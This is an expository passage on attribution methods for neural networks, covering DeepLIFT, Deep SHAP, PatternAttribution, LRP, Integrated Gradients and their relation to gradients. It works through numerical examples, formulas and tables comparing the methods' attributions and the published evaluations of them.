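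$$m_{\Delta x\,\Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x\,\Delta t}}{\Delta x}, \qquad m_{\Delta x_i\,\Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i\,\Delta y_j}\; m_{\Delta y_j\,\Delta t}.$$

Here $C_{\Delta x\,\Delta t}$ is the contribution of $x$ to the change in $t$. A multiplier resembles a derivative, but it describes a finite change instead of an infinitesimal one. The second formula is a chain rule through the units $y_j$ of the intermediate layer. For a connection in a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the *Rescale* rule sets the multiplier to the change in the output divided by the change in the input. If the input has hardly changed, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

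In the saturated network with a reference of (0, 0), the sum entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2, and $p$ and $q$ each receive 0.5. In the threshold case, with a reference of 0, the input receives 0.01 and the bias receives nothing. DeepLIFT never assigns anything to a bias, because a bias is the same for the input and the reference and cancels from the difference.

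For the example network, take the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 1). A rises from −4 to 6:

| Hidden unit | Sum, reference → input | ReLU output | Multiplier of the ReLU | Weight into A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −2 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 4/6 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 1 | −1 |
| $h_3$ | −3 → −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 1 |

The multiplier of $x_1$ is 5, the sum of 3 × 4/6 × 2 = 4 through $h_1$ and (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1 through $h_2$. Since $x_1$ has changed by 2, it receives an attribution of 10, and $x_2$ receives none because it has not changed. Multiplying the gradient by the change in input gives 14 because this treats $h_1$ as active over the whole change, although $h_1$ becomes active only when $x_1$ passes 2/3.

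### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues let users choose DeepLIFT's reference input and suggest picking whatever they want to measure differences against. For digits, they used an all-zero image, since the background is zero. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies. Sarpong and Commey say that not stating the chosen reference is a common source of misleading DeepLIFT scores.

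DeepLIFT normally explains the logit, because completeness can distort contributions to a probability. If a sigmoid turns $p + q$ into a probability and the reference is zero for both, then at (50, 0) the probability has risen from 0.5 to almost 1, and $p$ receives 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still about 1, so $p$ and $q$ receive 0.25 each. The contribution of $p$ to the probability has halved, although its contribution to the logit has doubled.

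However, a logit does not reflect the scores of the other classes. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes. With a zero reference, Rescale gives (14, −8) for A and (−12, 14) for B in the example network. The average is (1, 3), so the adjusted contributions, which show how each feature favours one class over the other, are (13, −11) for A and (−13, 11) for B.

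### RevealCancel, and how positive and negative scores mix

Rescale can still assign zero contribution to an input that matters. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $\min(p, q) = p - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$. With $p = 5$, $q = 3$ and a reference of zero, the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its multiplier is 1. The contributions through the ReLU are therefore 5 from $p$ and −3 from $q$. Subtracting them from the direct contributions, which are 5 from $p$ and 0 from $q$, leaves 0 for $p$ and 3 for $q$. Rescale thus attributes the whole output to $q$, although the minimum would be zero if either number were zero.

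Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, include Rescale among the methods that satisfy their three principles of fair allocation. A feature must receive all of its independent effect, and features that act together must share all of their joint effect, with none going to other features. The principles do not specify how features should divide a joint effect, so they allow a very uneven split.

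Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, *RevealCancel*, divides the change entering a ReLU into a positive part $\Delta x^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x^-$. It then measures the effect of each part twice, once without the other and once after it, and takes the average. For the positive part,

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

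where $f$ is the ReLU and $x^0$ is the sum at the reference. The formula for $\Delta y^-$ exchanges the two parts. In the minimum network, the positive part of 5 adds 5 on its own and 2 after the negative part, which averages 3.5. The negative part contributes −1.5. After the final subtraction, $p$ and $q$ receive 1.5 each.

The rule also changes the attributions for logit A with a zero reference:

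| Hidden unit | Change entering the ReLU | Change leaving it (RevealCancel) |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | +6 from $x_1$, −2 from $x_2$ | +5, −1 |
| $h_2$ | +4 from $x_2$, −2 from $x_1$ | +3, −1 |
| $h_3$ | +2 from $x_1$, −3 from $x_2$ | +1, −1 |

With weights of 2, −1 and 1 into A, RevealCancel gives $x_1$ a contribution of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 and $x_2$ a contribution of −2 − 3 − 1 = −6. Rescale gives (14, −8), the same as gradient × input. The difference comes from $h_1$, where Rescale passes on 6 and −2 instead of 5 and −1, while the changes at $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel. RevealCancel assigns contributions through $h_3$ although it is inactive for this input, because it would be active if $x_2$ were zero.

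DeepLIFT keeps separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts of every unit, but the two can mix when they pass through a linear layer. In the example, $x_1$ receives an attribution of 12, of which 11 comes through the positive parts of $h_1$ and $h_3$ and 1 through the negative part of $h_2$, because $x_1$ suppresses a unit that counts against A. Sixt and colleagues identify this mixing as the reason DeepLIFT's maps still depend on the later layers.

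### Experiments with digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested whether the scores could identify which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy. For an image of an 8, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They measured how far the network's output shifted from 8 toward 3.

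Shrikumar and colleagues' box plots for 1,000 images show larger shifts for DeepLIFT with RevealCancel than for gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT did worse with Rescale than with RevealCancel. The test suits DeepLIFT because erasing a pixel sets it to zero, which is also DeepLIFT's reference here. However, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients used the same reference, so this does not explain DeepLIFT's lead over them. Those two methods performed about equally well, which suggests that saturation is uncommon in this network.

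The DNA experiment was a better test of saturation and joint effects, because Shrikumar and colleagues knew the right answer from having built the sequences themselves. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both proteins' patterns, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. One network learned to detect GATA1 patterns, TAL1 patterns, and the presence of both.

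Guided backpropagation × input gave TAL1 patterns positive scores for the GATA1 task, where they are irrelevant. Gradient × input scores jumped once a pattern was strong enough, so some weak chance matches received high scores, as in the threshold example. For the task that required both patterns, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave the TAL1 pattern a score of zero or below. RevealCancel did not do this for strong TAL1 patterns.

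The best version of DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. An inactive convolutional unit has probably received only noise, and Rescale assigns no contribution to its inputs. RevealCancel can still assign those inputs positive and negative contributions, as it does for $h_3$, which is useful when a unit is inactive because the evidence for and against it cancelled out.

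DeepLIFT also has difficulty with networks that multiply activations, such as gated recurrent networks. Ancona and colleagues give the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, which outputs 1 at $p = 2$ and $q = 1$. If the backward pass uses Rescale for the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative for the multiplication, each input receives an attribution of 1, so the attributions sum to twice the output. Ancona and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT's attributions for gated recurrent networks were not meaningful.

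### Deep SHAP

The averaging in RevealCancel comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. For each feature, one adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that occurs when this feature joins. If $f(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others are missing, and $F$ is the set of all features, then

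$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

In the example network, with zero standing for a missing feature, adding $x_1$ first changes A by 14 and adding it second changes A by 10, for an average of 12. For $x_2$, the changes are −4 and −8, which average −6. RevealCancel gives exactly these averages because in each hidden unit one input makes up the whole positive part and the other the whole negative part. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) explains that the rule computes exact Shapley values for the two parts and then passes them on linearly. In larger networks, the rule therefore only approximates the Shapley values of the inputs.

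In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger in every combination of features. DeepLIFT satisfies the first two conditions but can violate the third. Lundberg and Lee had observed in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) that DeepLIFT's values are Shapley values for a linearized version of the network.

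Exact Shapley values are impractical for most networks because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee's *Deep SHAP* instead computes them for small components of the network. It divides each component's Shapley values by the changes in its inputs to get multipliers, then combines the multipliers using DeepLIFT's chain rule. The reference represents the average input. The approximation assumes that the features are independent and treats the network as linear between components.

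For an activation function with a single input, the Shapley value of that input is the whole change in output, so Deep SHAP gives the same result as Rescale. The two differ at components such as max-pooling, where Shrikumar and colleagues had used the gradient and left a better rule as an open question. Lundberg and Lee gave the example of three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 points and together earned five dollars, one for each point of the highest score. The gradient assigns all five dollars to the first man. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the second man would have earned four dollars without the first. When 52 people were asked to divide the money, their most common answer was much closer to the Shapley values than to DeepLIFT's result.

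Lundberg and Lee also repeated the digit-erasing test on 20 images. The newer version of DeepLIFT did better than the original, and Shapley estimates also performed well. Those estimates came from Kernel SHAP, a slower method that here ran the network on 50,000 altered inputs. The experiment supports Shapley values as a target but does not test Deep SHAP's backward pass.

According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT over many references rather than using one. The attributions then add up to the output minus the average output over the references. In the example network, averaging Rescale over (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives:

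| Method | Reference | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Change in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change in input | (0, 1) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 10 |
| Rescale | (0, 1) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rescale | (0, 0) | 14 | −8 | 6 | 6 |
| RevealCancel | (0, 0) | 12 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deep SHAP | average over both | 12 | −4 | 8 | 8 |

The exact Shapley values average (11, −3), so Deep SHAP's attributions here add up to the right total but are divided incorrectly between the two features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports the same problem more generally and traces DeepLIFT's bias to its chain rule and its local approximations. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation was less biased in an experimental comparison, but it needs at least one model evaluation per feature.

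### PatternAttribution and weights that cancel noise

All these rules accept weight times input, or weight times change in input, as the right attribution for a linear model. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, disagreed. They considered data with two inputs,

$$x = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} y + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\varepsilon,$$

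where $y$ is the quantity to predict and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Only the first input contains the signal, but both contain the noise. The best linear model has weights $w = (1, -1)$, since $x_1 - x_2 = y$. The second weight is as large as the first although the second input contains no information about $y$. The model needs it to remove the noise.

If $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, the input is (4, 3), and weight times input gives (4, −3). Most of that attribution comes from noise, which cancels in the model's output but not in the heatmap. The $w^2$ rule gives (0.5, 0.5), which attributes half the output to the second input. Kindermans and colleagues regard (1, 0) as the correct attribution because it is the product of the weights and the signal alone.

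The weights cannot reveal the direction of the signal. If the noise were twice as strong in the second input, the best weights would be (1, −0.5), although the signal would be unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues therefore learn the direction from data. For a linear unit with output $y = w^\top x$, they use the pattern

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[x, y]$ measures how each input varies together with the output and $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the output. In the example, the second input varies independently of $y$, so the pattern is (1, 0). Researchers in brain imaging already used this formula to interpret linear models.

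A ReLU complicates matters because it blocks negative sums. The weights only have to cancel the noise that occurs when the unit is active, and this may differ from the noise in the rest of the data. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for the active cases:

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}.$$

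$\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs for which $w^\top x$ is positive, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. In these averages, $y$ is the unit's sum before the ReLU.

*PatternNet* computes the gradient but replaces each weight with the corresponding entry of the pattern $a_+$, and the result shows the detected signal. *PatternAttribution* instead multiplies each weight by that entry, giving $w \odot a_+$, and produces a heatmap of contributions to the output. In the linear example, PatternAttribution multiplies the output of 1 by (1 × 1, −1 × 0) and returns (1, 0).

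PatternAttribution is also a form of deep Taylor decomposition. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes it as searching for each neuron's root point in the direction of that neuron's pattern. Moving from (4, 3) along the pattern (1, 0) leads to the root (3, 3), which contains only the noise. Deep Taylor decomposition chooses its direction from the range of permitted inputs, whereas PatternAttribution learns it from the inputs that actually occur.

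### How well the patterns performed

Kindermans and colleagues first tested the patterns one unit at a time in VGG-16. They learned the patterns from half of the ImageNet training images, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear model could predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the remainder should not predict the output.

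Using the weights as the signal direction was hardly better than a random direction, except in the first layer. The learned patterns removed much more of the information. The simple and ReLU versions performed similarly in the convolutional layers, but the ReLU version was better in the fully connected ones. These results, from 50,000 validation images not used to learn the patterns, are good evidence that weights in a deep network also serve largely to cancel structured noise.

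Kindermans and colleagues then used the deletion test of Samek, Binder and colleagues to compare whole heatmaps, but replaced each patch with its average colour instead of random colours. PatternAttribution with the ReLU patterns reduced the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin. Weight times input came second, closely followed by the direction of the weights. The simple patterns beat only a random order.

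It is surprising that the simple patterns did poorly here, because they had done well in the first test. Evidently, estimating the signal well at most units does not guarantee a good heatmap for the whole network. The patterns for different units may also be too similar. Sixt and colleagues show that multiplying a unit's weights by the covariance of its inputs gives the simple pattern, up to scale. This multiplication pulls all the patterns in a layer toward the direction in which the inputs vary most.

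The attribution (1, 0) is right for the linear example if the user wants to know where the information about $y$ is. It doesn't show that raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the model's output by 1, which a user needs to know to find a faulty sensor or predict the effect of an intervention. PatternAttribution also depends on the data used to learn the patterns, so changing the noise in that data can change the explanation for the same network and input.

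## How the propagation rules relate to the gradient, 2016 to 2023

LRP-0 and gradient × input both gave (14, −8) for logit A of the example network because the two methods agree in every ReLU network. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Not Just A Black Box*, an early paper on DeepLIFT, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.

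### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The proof shows that each unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the logit $f$ with respect to that activation. This is clear for the last hidden layer, where a unit with activation $a$ and weight $w$ into the logit receives $aw$, and the derivative is $w$. Now suppose it holds in some layer, so that $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. In the layer below, LRP-0 gives

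$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\; a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

An active ReLU unit has $a_j = z_j$, so the two cancel. An inactive unit has $a_j = 0$ and contributes nothing, just as its zero slope removes it from the chain rule. The last step is the chain rule, and the same argument applies at each layer back to the input.

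In the example network, $x_1$ receives 6/4 × 8 from $h_1$, and the 8 is 4 × 2, so the activation of 4 cancels. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient × input therefore gives the exact limit of LRP-ε as ε goes to zero, without the division that required a stabiliser. The proof also covers max-pooling if the largest input receives all the relevance.

The sum $z_j$ must include the bias. In the earlier case where $h_1$ has a bias of 1, dividing by the inputs' contributions alone would give (17, −9) instead of (14, −8), which still conserves relevance but no longer matches gradient × input.

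Kindermans and colleagues saw the equality as partly favorable to LRP-0, because a ReLU network acts as a linear function on any one input and LRP-0 correctly divides up that function. But LRP-0 also treats every part of the input as signal. They added increasing amounts of noise to handwritten digits and compared LRP-0 and plain gradient maps from a network with 200 hidden units. Without noise, the LRP-0 maps were crisp, partly because blank pixels had the value zero and so received no relevance. As the noise increased, the LRP-0 maps deteriorated while the gradient maps stayed fairly stable. This was a visual comparison on a few digits, but it shows that multiplying by the input can make a map look sharp for reasons unrelated to the network.

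### LRP as a chain rule with different slopes

The equality depends on the ReLU, whose slope is 1 when it is active, the same as its output divided by its input. Other nonlinearities lack this property. Ancona and colleagues proved a more general result that covers them. They kept the sum over paths from the chain rule and replaced the slope of each nonlinearity with a function $g$:

$$\frac{\partial^g f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod g(z)\Big).$$

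If $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, $z$ is the sum entering it, and $\bar z$ is that sum at the reference input $x'$, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Slope $g$ | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP-ε, with small ε | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar z))/(z - \bar z)$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

The proof for LRP is the same as the one above, except that $a_j/z_j$ no longer equals 1, so it stays in the formula as the new slope. For DeepLIFT, the multipliers already follow a chain rule, so we only have to check that they match the entries in the table.

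A tanh unit, whose output levels off at 1, shows how LRP differs from the gradient. At $z = 2$ its output is 0.96 but its slope is only 0.07, so little gradient passes through it. LRP uses 0.96/2 = 0.48, which is the average slope between 0 and 2. With a sigmoid, the ratio of output to input is no longer an average slope, because the output at zero is 0.5. At $z = 0.01$ the true slope is 0.25, but LRP uses about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε did not produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU), and suspected that these large ratios concentrated the attribution on a few features.

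A large ε also makes the result differ from gradient × input, because it reduces the slope of an active ReLU from 1 to $z/(z + \varepsilon)$. Units with small $z$ then contribute less than they do in the gradient.

LRP-α1β0 departs further from the gradient because it changes the weights as well as the slopes. For non-negative inputs, it is equivalent to a backward pass that sets negative weights to zero and uses the slope $a_j/z_j^+$, a unit's activation divided by the sum of its positive contributions. For logit A, this slope is 6/8 at the output and 4/6 at $h_1$. The attribution of $x_1$ is its value times the weights and slopes along the path, 2 × 3 × 4/6 × 2 × 6/8 = 6.

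With the slope formula, a few lines of code can turn a gradient into LRP-ε. The user changes the backward pass to multiply the signal at each nonlinearity by $\sigma(z)/(z + \varepsilon)$ instead of by the derivative, computes the gradient as usual, and multiplies the result by the input. Convolutions and other linear layers need no new code. A plain ReLU network with a negligible ε doesn't need the change to the backward pass either.

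The replacement differs slightly from the original rule because it does not stabilise the relevance of the output unit, which has no nonlinearity. With ε = 1, it gives (10.93, −5.87) for the example network, while stabilising every layer gave (9.37, −5.03).

### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated Gradients averages the ordinary gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies it by the change in each feature:

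$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

In the example network, the path from the reference (0, 1) changes only $x_1$, from 0 to 2. The derivative of A with respect to $x_1$ is 1 for the first third of the path and 7 after $h_1$ becomes active. The average is 5, so the attributions are (10, 0), the same as DeepLIFT's. This is the only complete result that assigns zero to the unchanged feature.

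Integrated Gradients and Rescale agree for every reference in this network because it has a single hidden layer. The sum entering each hidden unit changes at a constant rate along the line from the reference to the input, so the average slope of the unit's ReLU equals the difference quotient that Rescale uses. In a deeper network, the sums entering later units no longer change at a constant rate. Rescale also multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, while Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes, and these generally give different results.

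Two ways of writing the same function make this visible:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(p-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(q)\big), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(q)\big).$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree for all $p$ and $q$, since both are zero when $p$ is below 1. At $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, both output 1. With a zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives $p$ and $q$ attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both functions, while Rescale gives (2, −1) for $f_1$ and (1.5, −0.5) for $f_2$.

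*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions. Training could produce either network by chance, and a difference between their attributions would give the user no information about the function they both compute. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this objection to both methods.

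The verdict does not apply to every LRP rule. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals gradient × input if the bias is included in the denominator, so its input attributions depend only on the function. It gives (3, −1) for both versions above, with the remaining −1 assigned to the bias. The same equality undermines another claim in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that LRP uses a baseline to avoid the gradient's problem with saturation. In the paper's example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU is inactive and LRP-0 assigns 0 to $x$, as the gradient does. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, with a reference of zero, both assign it 1.

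Invariance is also not obviously desirable for every purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output may want different explanations for $f_1$ and $f_2$. But the difference should then reflect something about the computation, and (2, −1) does not seem more informative than (1.5, −0.5).

The argument for the straight path is based on symmetry. Any path along which the features move from reference to input without reversing direction gives a complete and implementation-invariant method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that only the straight path always gives equal attributions to two interchangeable features with equal values. Shapley values also meet this condition if averaging over several paths is allowed. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley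 values give (0.5, 0.5). The paper calls a preference between them somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey caution that the uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Products of two units

Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can lose completeness on the product $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness on the same product. At (2, 1), with a zero reference, it attributes 0.75 to $p$ and 0.25 to $q$, which add up to the output of 1.

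In Ancona and colleagues' formulation, DeepLIFT fails on this counterexample because it uses the ordinary derivative at the multiplication. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a different multiplier for products in 2016. Each factor's multiplier is the other factor's reference value plus half of the other factor's change. Here both factors rise from 0 to 1, so both multipliers are 0.5 and each input receives 0.5. The counterexample therefore does not apply to every version of DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues note that LRP with an adjusted rule for products has produced interesting results on LSTMs, a common type of gated recurrent network, but that such adjustments do not fit the simple replacement of slopes.

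### Measuring the differences with Sensitivity-n

None of these methods can match the effect of removing every group of features in a nonlinear network, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close they come. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every group of $n$ features, their attributions add up to the drop in output when all of them are set to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{S=0}) \qquad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n.$$

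In the example network, removing $x_1$ lowers A by 10. Removing $x_2$ changes the three hidden units to 6, 0 and 2, so A rises by 8, from 6 to 14. The attributions (10, −8) therefore satisfy the condition for $n = 1$ but not for $n = 2$, because removing both inputs lowers A by 6. LRP-0 gives (14, −8), which satisfies the condition only for $n = 2$.

For real networks, they drew 100 random groups for each tested size, from one feature to about 80% of all features. They then computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the drop in output, averaged over 1,000 inputs. The networks were:

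| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected, with four different nonlinearities | 97.9–98.1% |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional, with the same four | 98.6–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-like photographs | Inception V3 | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | Fully connected | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM | 87.3% |

Ancona and colleagues published the correlations as curves, without a table of values. Removing one feature at a time necessarily had a perfect correlation for groups of one, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. For larger groups, they recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, which capture more of the features' joint effects. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were very close on every task except the LSTM, so DeepLIFT can often replace Integrated Gradients with less computation, even though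 the two differ in principle.

On the fully connected review network, all methods agreed, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every group size. Each word apparently contributed independently of the others, so the network was nearly linear and the choice of method did not matter. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. Results on the smaller networks also clearly showed that inputs can count against a class. LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor decomposition cannot show this when they start from a positive logit.

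The experiment has two limits. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution would leave the score unchanged. For the digits, Ancona and colleagues set the background to −1 and the strokes to 1, so removing a pixel by setting it to zero turned it grey. The test therefore compares the methods with the network's response to grey speckles, which may differ from its response to missing strokes.

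### Fourteen methods as ways of dividing Taylor terms

Slopes describe only some of the rules, and Deng and colleagues looked for a description that also covers LRP-αβ, Shapley values and occlusion. They expand the network's output around a reference and sort the terms into two kinds. A term that contains a single feature is an independent effect of that feature, and a term that contains several features is an interaction. Every attribution is then a weighted sum,

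$$R_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S),$$

where $\psi(j)$ is the total independent effect of feature $j$, $J(S)$ is the total interaction among the features in $S$, and the weights depend on the method.

One example is a classifier for study rooms with the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, which is 5 when all three objects are present. Shapley values give the book its own 3 and a third of the interaction, about 3.67 in total. Removing one object at a time gives the book 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each, which counts the interaction three times. Integrated Gradients splits an interaction among its variables in proportion to their exponents, so $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ is split 2:1:2.

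Deng and colleagues then propose three principles. The terms a method covers should leave little of the output unexplained, no effect should go to a feature that is not involved in it, and each effect should be allocated exactly once. Their verdicts are:

| Methods | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | Low approximation error |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor decomposition | No allocation to unrelated features |
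| Occlusion of single features, Prediction Difference (occlusion averaged over several replacement values) | Complete allocation |
| Occlusion of patches | Both of the allocation principles |
| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (the same, averaged over references), Shapley values, both DeepLIFT rules, Deep SHAP | None |

Gradient × input fails because it uses only first-order terms. For $p^2$ at $p = 3$, it returns 18 instead of 9. LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor decomposition fail because they scale the positive contributions to match a fixed share of the unit's output. If two negative inputs interact, these methods assign part of the interaction's effect to the positive inputs.

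The first verdict does not fully apply to ReLU networks. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input and LRP-0 attributions sum to the logit with no error. Deng and colleagues replace ReLU with smooth activations such as softplus because ReLU lacks the derivatives that the expansion needs. But LRP-ε equals gradient × input only with ReLU, so the verdict relies on two incompatible assumptions.

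For LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, the results also concern only one layer at a time. Deng and colleagues give Rescale and Integrated Gradients the same formula, but the two methods gave different attributions for $f_1$ above, where one ReLU feeds another. In their numerical check, Deng and colleagues found errors below 3% for seven methods, but they tested none of the methods with layer-wise propagation rules.

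Methods that satisfy the principles can still give misleading attributions. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 1) it outputs 0, but without $x_2$ it would output 0.9. With a zero reference, LRP, Rescale and Integrated Gradients all give both inputs zero, which hides that $x_2$ suppressed $x_1$. Shapley values give $x_1$ 0.45 and $x_2$ −0.45. In the fully connected networks that Dejl and colleagues studied, an average of 49% of units took part in conflicts of this kind that gradient-based methods neglect.

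*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) included an unbiased choice of reference among its three principles, but the later version dropped it. Deng and colleagues do not claim in the later paper that a method satisfying all three of its principles is ideal. In their tests, such methods were usually better at predicting the effect of removing pixels, but only slightly better at locating objects.

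### Competing classifications

Since LRP-0 is both a propagation rule and, in ReLU networks, a gradient method, researchers have sorted the family in conflicting ways. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, separate gradients from what they call attribution propagation, but place guided backpropagation with the gradients although it alters the backward pass. The table compares five classifications:

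| Source | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | LRP and DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* | Gradient | Other backpropagation | Other backpropagation | Path method |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Gradient | Gradient | Attribution propagation | Gradient |
| Deng and colleagues, 2021 | Local | Local | Global | Global |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | Gradient | Not classified | Backpropagation | Gradient |
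| Dejl and colleagues | Gradient | Not classified | Enhanced gradient (Rescale only) | Enhanced gradient |

The words "local" and "global" come from Ancona and colleagues. A local attribution describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, and a global one describes a feature's contribution relative to a reference. The gradient is local and gradient × input is global, although both use the same backward pass.

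The label matters when someone applies a finding about a group of methods to each method in it. A test of gradient × input on a ReLU network also tests LRP-0, but it provides no evidence about LRP-α1β0. A fault found in "LRP" may affect only the rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are both borderline cases under the working definition given at the start. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the input, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. Each backward pass computes an ordinary gradient, so the method satisfies implementation invariance, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes.

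Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It computes the ordinary gradient of a class score only down to the last convolutional layer, averages it over all positions in each feature map, and uses these averages to weight the maps:

$$\text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \text{average of } \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k} \text{ over all positions}.$$

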